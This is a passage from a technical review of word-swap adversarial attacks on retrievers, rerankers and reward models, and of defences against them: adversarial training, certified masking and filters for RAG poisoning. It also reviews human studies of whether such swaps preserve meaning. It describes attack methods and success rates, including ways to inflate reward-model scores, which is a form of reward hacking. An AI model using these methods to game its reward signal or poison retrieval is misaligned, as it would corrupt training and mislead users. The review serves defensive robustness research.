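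The small number of models is a harder limit. The comparison covers one retriever, one reranker and four reward models built from Llama models. Role, size and model family change together, so the reversal could be a property of reward models, of Llama models or of models with at least a billion parameters. Attacks on a retriever built from a language model of that size, such as one of the larger Qwen3 Embedding models, would help to distinguish these explanations.

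### Attacks with a single word

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, January 2026) uses a much weaker criterion for success and allows far fewer edits. It tests attacks on two rerankers, one built on BERT and one on the language model T5, using the same 97 TREC queries with 100 candidate passages for each. Each attack may insert or substitute one word, and it succeeds if the passage rises by at least one place.

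Neither gradients nor a masked language model choose the word. The attack averages the word vectors of the query and takes the vocabulary word closest to that average, which Karmakar and colleagues call the query centre. They use counter-fitted vectors, the same kind that PRADA uses for its synonyms. The word then goes into the passage in one of three ways:

- at the very beginning
- in place of the word in the passage that is most similar to it
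- at one of 20 positions where the gradient is largest, after the attack has scored all 20 and kept the best

The table gives success rates on the 2019 and 2020 queries. For comparison, it includes PRADA, which Karmakar and colleagues ran with direct access to the rerankers' gradients instead of a substitute model.

| Attack | BERT reranker, 2019 / 2020 | T5 reranker, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Word at the beginning | 56.6% / 44.2% | 57.5% / 50.2% |
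| Most similar word replaced | 38.1% / 30.9% | 53.8% / 45.5% |
| Best of 20 positions | 91.0% / 87.1% | 65.2% / 59.5% |
| PRADA | 96.7% / 97.7% | 69.8% / 59.6% |

On the BERT reranker with the 2019 queries, the best one-word attack changed 1.5% of a passage's tokens, compared with 12.3% for PRADA. The one-word attack moved passages up 13 places on average, and PRADA moved them up 18.

These rates look similar to those of Tamber and colleagues, but rising one place is a much weaker result than reaching first place, which took HotFlip a mean of 62 steps on the Qwen reranker. Small rises can still matter when a system passes only the top of the list to the next stage. Passages in roughly 40th to 80th place were the easiest to move, perhaps because those near the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help.

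Choosing among 20 positions helped far more on the BERT reranker than on the T5 one. On the 2019 queries, it raised the success rate over inserting the word at the beginning by 34 percentage points for BERT and 8 for T5. The gradient may not be the reason for either gain, because the attack scores 20 versions of the passage and keeps the best, while the simpler attack tries only one. Karmakar and colleagues did not test 20 randomly chosen positions for comparison.

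## What training against swaps protects

The usual defence against swap attacks is adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues trained all three kinds of scorer on several kinds of edit, including HotFlip swaps, and then repeated the attacks. None of their models trained on MLM-guided swaps, so the MLM attack tests whether the protection extends to other kinds of edit.

### The training rule

HotFlip training makes one gradient-guided swap in each training text $x$ and compares the edited text $x'$ with the original. If the edited text scores higher, the model pays a penalty:

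$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+w\cdot\max\big(0,\ s(q,x')-s(q,x)\big)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the ordinary loss from comparing good and bad texts, and the weight $w$ sets the strength of the adversarial training.

If a swap raises a response's reward from 1.2 to 1.7, the excess is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The strongest HotFlip training of the reward model multiplies this by $w=16$, giving a penalty of 4, about twenty times the untrained model's ordinary loss on held-out data (0.184). If training reduces the excess to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.16. Because the excess is squared, the penalty is heavy for large increases and very light for small ones. A swap that lowers the score adds no penalty.

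The retriever needs much larger weights because its cosines differ by small amounts. The square of a 0.02 rise is 0.0004, so even the strongest setting, $w=2{,}048$, gives a penalty of only 0.82.

The rule covers only the first step away from a normal text. A search can take 512 steps, and after the first few it works on garbled texts unlike any used in this training.

Tamber and colleagues trained other versions on four different alterations:

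- rudimentary manipulations (random string edits)
- small shifts of the token embeddings in a harmful direction, found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which need not correspond to any real word
- unrelated sentences or search queries that a language model inserted into the text
- paraphrases by a language model

Each method had weak, medium and strong versions. A combined defense used the medium version of every method except paraphrasing, which had given little protection.

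### Reward models

The table gives attack success rates on the reward model, with mean steps in brackets.

| Training | HotFlip-guided swaps | MLM-guided swaps | Rudimentary manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 93.3% (97.9) |
| HotFlip, medium | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 73.7% (226) |
| HotFlip, strong | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) | 30.3% (403) |
| Rudimentary, strong | 70.0% (281) | 95.0% (106) | 29.7% (408) |
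| Combined, medium | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 62.7% (276) |

After strong HotFlip training, HotFlip succeeds on 126 of 300 rejected responses, down from 286. The masked-language-model attack still succeeds on 269, down from 298. A developer who tested the model only with HotFlip would greatly overestimate its robustness.

Strong HotFlip training does slow the MLM attack. If the reported means count failed attacks as 512 steps, successful attacks took about 97 steps on average after the training, up from about 45 before. The mean number of scorings per response rose from about 12,000 to 36,000.

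The same training also cut the success rate of random edits, which use no gradients, from 93.3% to 30.3%, so less useful gradients cannot be the whole reason for HotFlip's decline.

The combined version did worse against both swap attacks than strong HotFlip training alone. But its HotFlip component has a weight of only 0.5, compared with 16 in the strong version, so this result is weak evidence about whether combining methods helps. The attacks needed slightly more steps against the combined version than against medium HotFlip training, which also uses a weight of 0.5.

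### Retrievers and rerankers

Training has a smaller effect on the search models.

| Scorer and training | HotFlip-guided swaps | MLM-guided swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever, none | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Retriever, HotFlip strong | 100% (21.8) | 99.7% (38.8) |
| Retriever, rudimentary strong | 100% (24.3) | 99.7% (46.2) |
| Retriever, combined medium | 100% (24.2) | 100% (44.0) |
| Reranker, none | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
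| Reranker, HotFlip strong | 89.0% (188) | 92.8% (107) |
| Reranker, rudimentary strong | 92.1% (168) | 88.7% (138) |
| Reranker, combined medium | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) |

Strong HotFlip training adds about five steps to either attack on the retriever and prevents almost no flips. Training the retriever on random edits works better, even against HotFlip attacks. On the reranker, HotFlip training triples the number of steps a HotFlip attack takes but adds only about a fifth to the number an MLM-guided attack takes.

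Swap training also does little against inserted content. After strong HotFlip training, adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score on the reranker in 18.6% of cases, compared with 21.1% before training. Medium-strength training on inserted content reduced this to 0.2%, but HotFlip fooled that model slightly more easily than the untrained one, in 52.4 steps instead of 61.8.

### What the correlations measure

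Tamber and colleagues summarise transfer with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between training strength and robustness. It measures whether attacks take more steps each time the training gets stronger. For $n$ versions of a model without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a version's rank by training strength and its rank by step count. Suppose attacks on the texts for one query take 30 steps without adversarial training and 34, 33 and 40 steps after weak, medium and strong training. Only the middle two are out of order, so $\sum d^2=2$ and $\rho=0.8$. A value of 1 means that the number of steps always rises with strength, and 0 means no consistent trend.

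These are the correlations for resistance to the MLM attack:

| Training on | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip swaps | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Rudimentary manipulations | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Inserted content | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Random edits beat HotFlip swaps as training material on the retriever and the reranker, while HotFlip has a slight lead on the reward model.

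The correlation measures how regular the improvement is, not how large it is. For example, rudimentary training has almost the same correlation on the retriever and the reward model, but it raises the mean number of MLM steps from 33.9 to 46.2 on the retriever and from 48.6 to 106 on the reward model.

The low correlation of 0.27 partly reflects the narrow range of HotFlip training strengths tested on the reranker. With HotFlip weights of 1, 2 and 4, the MLM attack needed 112, 111 and 107 steps, compared with 87.6 for the untrained reranker. Nearly all the benefit came with the weakest setting, and the small differences after that lower the correlation. The weights for rudimentary training ranged much more widely, from 1/16 to 64. Even so, the attack needed 138 steps against the reranker with the strongest rudimentary training, more than against any HotFlip-trained reranker.

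### Why random edits may transfer better

One explanation is that random edits change the text in more varied ways than HotFlip swaps, and some may be more like a change of word. HotFlip uses the current gradient to pick swaps, often choosing odd tokens that an MLM would rarely propose. A typo can also split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, so a single random edit may change more of the model's input than a HotFlip swap.

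HotFlip training may also leave the model vulnerable to harmful swaps. The penalty applies only to the swap that the gradient selects, so training can reduce it by changing the gradients until they select harmless swaps, while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the vocabulary. Training on random edits doesn't have this problem because the gradient doesn't select them.

The rudimentary training may also have been stronger. The same weight can produce very different penalties for the two kinds of edit, because a swap chosen to raise the score usually raises it more than a random edit does. Tamber and colleagues did not test these explanations. Training on random token swaps would help test them, because it would keep HotFlip's type of edit but remove the gradient.

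The first experiment with HotFlip training showed the opposite pattern. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained three versions of their character-level news classifier, each on a different kind of altered text, and attacked each version with HotFlip.

| Training | HotFlip success rate | Errors on normal text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.16% | 8.27% |
| Random character changes | 95.63% | 8.60% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 87.43% | 8.03% |
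| HotFlip character flips | 69.32% | 7.65% |

Training the classifier on random changes gave almost no protection, while training it on HotFlip changes reduced the attack's success by nearly a third and made the classifier more accurate. Training on random changes did substantially protect the later reward model against HotFlip.

Ebrahimi and colleagues added attacked texts to the training data as further examples to classify, whereas the later rule directly penalises any rise in score. They also flipped 20% of the characters in each text instead of making one swap. They attacked the trained models only with HotFlip, so their results show how well each kind of training protects against a gradient attack, but not how well HotFlip training protects against an attack without gradients.

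Even HotFlip attacks still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time after the training. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to training with a weaker attack than the one used in the test. To save time, they chose all the training flips from one backward pass and applied them together, while the test attack used a beam search that recalculated the gradient as it went.

### Training on MLM swaps

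The next step is to train on MLM-guided swaps themselves. Yoo and Qi (2021) did this for text classifiers in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. They attacked about 20% of the training data before each round of adversarial training and added the successful attacks to the original examples. One version took its replacements from BERT, and another took synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors.

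The table shows how often the MLM attack succeeded against a BERT classifier. The success rates are lower than those in most attack papers because the attack had to meet strict similarity limits.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on synonyms | Trained on MLM swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 76.6% | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 37.7% | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 47.1% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
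| SNLI sentence pairs | 77.9% | 76.7% | 37.1% |

Training on MLM swaps protected against MLM swaps much better than training on synonyms did, but the protection did not always extend to other attacks. TextFooler's success rate on the Yelp classifier rose from 55.9% to 67.7% after training on MLM swaps.

Accuracy on normal text also fell on all four datasets, by 2.4 percentage points on SNLI and by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the others. Synonym training slightly raised this accuracy on three of the four. Yoo and Qi suspect that some MLM swaps change the correct answer, so training on them would teach the model wrong answers.

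A scorer could have the same problem. If an MLM-guided swap improved a response, the penalty would train the reward model to ignore the improvement. The classifier results make it plausible that training against MLM-guided swaps would close part of the gap left by HotFlip training, but this would still need to be tested on a ranking model.

### Effects on ordinary performance

The adversarial training of Tamber and colleagues lowers accuracy on ordinary texts only slightly. They measure search models' accuracy with NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives most credit for placing highly relevant passages near the top. They measure reward models' accuracy as the share of preferences the model gets right. The table gives averages over twelve search datasets and two reward-model benchmarks.

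| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| HotFlip, strong | 56.3 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Rudimentary, strong | 57.2 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| Combined, medium | 57.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Most of the differences are under one point, and several are gains. However, the strongest embedding-shift training lowered the retriever's score on Natural Questions from 51.6 to 42.5, even though it raised the average to 57.3.

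Tamber and colleagues also used the combined training on 8-billion-parameter reward models, then trained chatbots, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the resulting rewards. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared their answers with those of chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model. With the medium-strength version and the lighter of two penalties for drifting from the original model, the judge preferred the new chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the old one's in 42.6%, and called the rest ties. The average advantage was small but statistically significant, at 0.07 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The new chatbots also drifted less from the original model, which is consistent with less reward hacking. The stronger version gave similar results with almost the same benchmark accuracy as the ordinary reward model, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain the advantage. But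 the combined training also includes inserted content and shifted embeddings, so the gain cannot be credited to swap training alone.

### Guarantees from random masking

Adversarial training gives no assurance against attacks that nobody has tried. Certified robustness aims to prove that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including untried ones. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to rerankers.

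Their method makes many copies of a passage, hides a random selection of words in each, and averages the scores of the copies. An attacker's words can affect only the copies in which they remain visible. If a passage has $T$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them and the attacker changes $R$, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}.$$

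Copies that show no changed word are identical before and after the attack. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the attack can raise the average by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the copies that show a changed word. If the average score of the passage in place $K$ exceeds that of the next passage by more than $\beta\Delta$, no lower-ranked passage can enter the top $K$.

The passages in the experiments average 58 words. If each copy hides about 90% of them, six remain visible. Changing three words then affects 28% of the copies, and changing 17, or roughly 30% of the passage, affects 89%. In the worst case, where $\beta=1$, the lead must exceed 0.28 for three changed words and 0.89 for 17. Hiding fewer words makes the guarantee much weaker. If each copy hides 30%, changing three words affects 98% of the copies.

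Liu and colleagues report guarantees for more than 20% of top-ten candidates against any change to up to 30% of the words. They also report that the method could certify the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonym list.

These guarantees are less strict than they sound. The true $\beta$ depends on the words the attacker chooses, but the published algorithm estimates it from random masks of the given document. An attacker who finds higher-scoring words could exceed the estimate. The theorem also multiplies the bound by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, which the derivation does not support. In the example above, this factor would be about one in 40 million, making the bound so small that almost any ranking would be certified. The experiments probably did not use the factor, since many queries failed certification.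 A defender who needs a strict guarantee can leave it out and set $\beta$ to 1.

In direct tests, the method reduced PRADA's success at moving passages into the top ten from 78.6% on an undefended BERT reranker to 33.3% with 60% of words hidden and 23.8% with 90% hidden. These attacks changed at most 5% of the text. But both swap attacks on the undefended reranker of Tamber and colleagues took more steps on average than a typical passage has words, so many of those attacks probably exceed even a 30% limit.

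Ranking quality falls only slightly. With 60% of words hidden, NDCG@10 on MS MARCO fell from 40.4 to 40.3. The main drawback is the extra computation. The experiments used 50 to 200 masked copies of each passage, so a list of 100 candidates needs 5,000 to 20,000 scorings per query instead of 100.

### Other recent defences

Some defences work on the documents without changing the scorer's parameters. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposed two for dense retrievers. RAGPart splits a document into fragments and averages their vectors, so a poisoned fragment has less influence. RAGMask hides one short stretch of a retrieved document at a time and removes any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query. Both reduced the success of HotFlip-style attacks, including one that spread its tokens through the document. A perplexity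 filter also caught gradient-based attacks but failed on readable ones, so it may also miss MLM-guided swaps, which the experiments did not include.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) filters documents after retrieval by looking for outliers in another model's internal representations. Its guarantee holds as long as most of the retrieved documents are unpoisoned, and the method assumes that the attacker cannot query that other model. The method suits a search that returns one poisoned passage among several good ones, but a reward model that scores a single response has no other responses to compare it with.

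*RAGuard* (2026) reports that adversarial training did not meaningfully help a retriever on documents from an unfamiliar field. The attack success rate started at 0.8%, which left little to reduce, and fell to 0.7%. The retriever rarely found the right documents even without an attack.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's final layer without retraining. This layer is a vector that the model multiplies with its internal representation of a response to get the reward. HARVE uses pairs of good and reward-hacking responses to find directions in that representation associated with hacking, then removes the vector's components along those directions. It outperformed fine-tuning on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The benchmark does not include swap searches, and an attacker could look for directions that the edit left in place.

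Researchers are also still working on certified defences against word substitution, but *S-GBT* (2026) tests its method on two older types of text classifier, not on ranking models.

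## Whether a word that fits the context keeps the meaning

A word swap can change the correct answer as well as the model's answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues warned of this when they extended HotFlip from characters to words. If an attack turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie", a sentiment classifier should change its prediction, so the new prediction doesn't indicate a fault in the model.

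To avoid such cases, they accepted a swap only if it met three constraints:

- the embeddings of the old and new words had a cosine similarity above 0.8
- both words were the same part of speech
- the old word was not a stop word, and the new word was not just another form of it

Under these rules, HotFlip fooled the classifier with one or two swaps in only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. One swap changed "good" to "terrific" in a complaint that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film. The rules also allowed "exudes" to become "infuses", although the two are not synonyms. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only their character edits on human readers, so they had no ratings of how well the 41 sentences kept their meaning.

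### Three properties of a swap

A swap is grammatical if the new sentence follows the rules of the language, contextually valid if the new word reads naturally in the sentence, and meaning-preserving if the text still says the same thing. Four swaps in "this was a good movie" show that a swap can meet some of these conditions but not others.

| Swap | Grammatical | Contextually valid | Meaning-preserving |
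|---|---|---|---|
| good → great | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| good → bad | Yes | Yes | No |
| good → liquid | Yes | No | No |
| movie → movies | No | No | Yes, a reader can still tell |

A masked language model (MLM) is trained to predict words that fit the context, and these words may not keep the original meaning. "This was a good movie" and "this was a bad movie" become the same input when the adjective is masked, so the model can suggest either adjective as a replacement for the other.

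More context can help. If the review continues "and I loved every minute", the model should give "bad" a lower probability. But writers often choose a word to add information that the rest of the text doesn't contain, and then the context can't rule out the alternatives. A better MLM would not solve this, because even perfect predictions would give "bad" a high probability in a sentence that people often write about bad films.

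*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BAE, an attack based on a masked language model. The original review said a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". BAE changed "bad" to "great", the classifier switched to positive with 56% confidence, and the attack counted as a success.

### Human ratings of synonym attacks

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the output of TextFooler and the genetic-algorithm attack, and both did poorly despite being meant to preserve meaning. These attacks take their synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors, not from a masked language model.

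For each combination of attack and dataset, crowd workers compared 100 successful attacks with the original texts. The two versions appeared side by side with the differences highlighted, and ten workers rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid attack.

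LanguageTool, a grammar checker, detected new errors in 38% of the edited texts. Workers shown a mix of original and TextFooler-edited film reviews could tell which ones a computer had altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. The new version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the sentences, and it rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

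| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → strict | Success rate, original → strict |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Attack success fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. The limit on word similarity mattered most. On Yelp, removing it raised success from 5.3% back to 74.6%, while removing the sentence limit raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

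Strict similarity limits also discard good swaps, so some of the lost attacks may have been valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust!*, where they found that workers accepted some swaps with similarities well below those limits.

### Human ratings of MLM-guided swaps

Hauser and colleagues compared two MLM-based attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE, with TextFooler and PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. They tested all four on BERT classifiers of news stories and Yelp reviews.

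The workers judged individual swaps instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 pairs within an 11-word fragment. They rated how much they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Source of new words | Mean, word pair alone | Mean, in context | Above 5 in context |
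|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The two MLM-based attacks scored lowest, with or without context. Showing the context raised their ratings and lowered those of PWWS, as one would expect if BERT's suggestions depend on the sentence and those from a synonym list don't. But the improvement was small, and the two tests used different pairs.

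The attacks can choose a word that fits the context but changes the meaning, and some workers at first accepted such swaps. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context.

They then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, requiring every swap in the text to pass. If a share $v$ of swaps passes and a share $p(i)$ of attacks makes $i$ swaps, the estimate is

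$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,v^i.$$

With a pass mark of 5, about 4% of successful attacks were valid for TextFooler, slightly fewer for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

The rule is strict because every swap must pass for an attack to count as valid. If 7% of BERT-Attack's swaps pass, an attack with one swap has a 7% chance of being valid, and an attack with two has only a 0.5% chance. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on attacks that changed a single word. It also treats the swaps as independent, and one poor swap rules out a long review whose overall verdict may still be clear. The ratings of individual swaps are better evidence than the percentages for whole attacks.

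A further test shows that the MLM-based attacks relied heavily on words with other meanings. Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words, the minimum TextFooler already used. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on news stories and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp. BAE's fell from 14.3% on news stories and 31.5% on Yelp to below 0.5% on both.

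### What the shortlists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted replacement words by type to find out where bad swaps come from. They first examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in successful attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word or its relatives. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but a reviewer who writes "I highly recommend it" does not mean "I highly urge it".

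Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 candidates that each of the other three methods proposed for a word. Two of these methods use BERT, one with the original word masked and one with it visible. The table shows the average counts as shares of the 30 candidates.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
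| Synonym, wrong sense | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Antonym | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Other form of the word | 5.2% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| None of these | 90.7% | 96.4% | 93.3% |

Leaving the word visible, as BERT-Attack does, gives more synonyms than masking it. This supports Li and colleagues' argument, but the gain is tiny, and a list of 30 candidates still contains less than one synonym on average.

Antonyms are also rare among the candidates, so replacing "good" with "bad" is not a typical error. Most candidates have no listed relation to the original word. This may be partly because the test used news stories, which contain many names and numbers, and these rarely have antonyms.

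The last row overstates the problem somewhat because WordNet is a narrow standard. Changing "good" to "excellent" can keep a sentence's meaning well enough even if WordNet does not list the words as synonyms. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the candidates in this group. The figures also describe the shortlists before any filter or classifier has chosen from them, so they are not directly comparable with the PWWS figures, which describe words the attack used.

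### Errors in automatic filters

Attacks often use automatic filters to remove bad swaps. Hauser and colleagues found that swaps with higher similarity scores were more likely to satisfy human judges, but Chiang and Lee found that each kind of filter missed many bad swaps.

A word-similarity filter works well against antonyms, which counter-fitted vectors are designed to keep far apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well the similarity score separated synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. The result was 0.98 against antonyms, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. Raising the minimum similarity therefore tends to remove true synonyms while keeping changes such as "recommend" to "recommends".

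Filters that compare whole sentences are even less sensitive to meaning, because two sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. This helps explain why BAE had the worst human ratings even though Hauser and colleagues ran it with a strict sentence-similarity threshold of 0.936.

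Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. The strict version of TextFooler used the same checker, so its recorded rate of zero new grammatical errors is too low. One of its successful attacks changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". This barely changes the meaning, so the classifier's switch from negative to positive is a real error, but many other attacks of this kind leave ungrammatical sentences.

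A filter can also fail because it compares the wrong texts. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler checked each edited version against the previous version instead of the original. With a limit of 0.88, each step can turn the sentence vector by about 28 degrees. Two steps in the same direction can therefore lower the similarity to the original to

$$\cos(2\arccos 0.88)=2\times0.88^2-1\approx0.55,$$

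and a third can bring it to about 0.09, although every step passes the filter. When Hauser and colleagues made the attack compare each version with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### BERT-Attack's own evaluation

Li and colleagues judged BERT-Attack much more favourably. They gave three annotators a shuffled set of original and attacked texts, 100 of each from IMDB and 100 of each from MNLI. The annotators scored each text's grammar and "semantic" quality and chose a label for it.

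| Texts | Semantic score (1–5) | Grammar score (1–5) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 4.1 | 3.9 | 91% |
| IMDB, attacked | 3.9 | 3.7 | 85% |
| MNLI, original | 3.9 | 4.0 | 90% |
| MNLI, attacked | 3.7 | 3.6 | 70% |

Much of the disagreement with Hauser and colleagues probably comes from the question the annotators answered. Even the original texts have a semantic score of only about 4. If the annotators had rated whether a text kept the original's meaning, an unchanged text should have scored 5. They may instead have rated whether each text made sense, which is closer to contextual validity.

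The studies also differed in what they showed annotators. An IMDB review has about 215 words and BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of them, so an annotator read a whole review with nine or ten altered words. Hauser and colleagues showed people the exact word that had changed. Morris and colleagues found that the wording of the question also matters, because people tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

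Choosing a label is a looser test than judging meaning, because a negative review can stay negative after several of its details change. Even so, annotators' accuracy on MNLI fell by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to edits to words that appeared in both sentences of a pair, but those edits may also have changed the correct answer.

The versions of the attack had different filters, too. Li and colleagues removed antonyms on sentiment tasks and set a minimum sentence similarity. The version that Hauser and colleagues tested required a similarity of only 0.2 and could replace up to 40% of the words, so some of its swaps might have failed the original filters.

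The two results are compatible. BERT-Attack can produce reviews that read well and mostly keep their label, even though most of its individual swaps change the sentence's meaning.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

These studies tested classifiers and masked language models from around 2018 to 2020. The most relevant recent study is *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). Its attack resembles the MLM-guided search of Tamber and colleagues, but it targets classifiers and can also delete words.

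Human judges found that only 7% of the attacked texts they examined kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These texts came from a fact-checking task, on which the attack averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. In one example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

The judges' sample was unusually difficult because it came entirely from the fact-checking task and 96% of the attacks targeted a classifier with adversarial training, which required a wider search. Fazla and colleagues suspect that deleted words caused much of the nonsense, but they attribute the changes in meaning to the MLM's proposals.

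Edits that people make for ordinary reasons preserve meaning much more often than edits chosen by an attack. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined 210 naturally occurring edits that had changed a reading-comprehension model's answer from right to wrong. Annotators could still find the correct answer after 86% of these edits. An attack search keeps whatever edits change the model's output, so it has more opportunity to select ones that change the meaning.

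Some recent papers use a language model to judge whether attacks preserve meaning. *LBA* (2026) asked GPT-4o to assess word-swap attacks on a BERT classifier. On short film reviews, GPT-4o scored the five attacks between 61% and 66% for preserved meaning and at most 38% for fluency. *Q-FAKER* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two attacked texts in 166 cases, with meaning preservation as one criterion. Such comparisons can show which attack preserves meaning better, but both texts in a pair may have changed it.

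A swap described as small can also change a fact in the text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) calls the replacement of "Congress" with "Senate" subtle. The new word fits the context and the story is still about politics, so a topic classifier should give the same answer. But the swap changes who acted in the story, and that matters to anyone searching for what the Senate did.

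Few studies of attacks on ranking models use human or AI judges to check whether the meaning is preserved, and researchers usually rely on automatic scores instead. *Led to Mislead* (2026) uses BERTScore, which compares the original and attacked documents token by token using a language model's vectors, and describes this approach as consistent with earlier work on ranking attacks. Karmakar and colleagues report that their one-word attacks keep more than 97% similarity to the original text. However, similarity scores change little when only a few words change, so an attack that inserted one badly chosen word could probably score about as high.

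Liu and colleagues say that, ideally, human readers would find the same meaning in every version of a document that an attacker may submit. Tamber and colleagues claim only that their MLM-guided swaps are "contextually plausible", and they do not measure whether the swaps preserve meaning.

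## What a higher score shows when the new words fit

An MLM-guided attack usually needs dozens of swaps to flip a ranking. Tamber and colleagues also ran a much shorter test, with a single edit to each text. The scorer fails if the edited text scores higher than the original, even if its rank stays the same. They used the same irrelevant passages and rejected responses as in the long searches, and tested models with each kind of adversarial training at medium strength.

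Combined training made the scorers more robust to all the edits, but the failure rate for MLM swaps fell only slightly and remained high. Tamber and colleagues caution that many of these failures may be "contextually valid" swaps, where a small change in score, even an increase, may not matter.

### Why a sound scorer can fail half the time

Suppose two texts answer a query equally well and differ in one word. A scorer will almost never give them exactly the same score. A test that swaps one word for the other records a failure if it starts from the lower-scoring text and a pass if it starts from the higher-scoring one. When either text is equally likely to be the original, the failure rate is 50%, however small the difference in score.

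Suppose a test makes one swap in each of 300 texts, and 120 of the swaps make the text worse while 180 are neutral. A scorer that lowers the score of every worsened text and moves the neutral ones up or down at random will raise about 90 scores. The test counts these as failures, so the failure rate is 30%, even though the scorer never raised the score of a worsened text. If all 300 swaps were neutral, the rate would be 50%.

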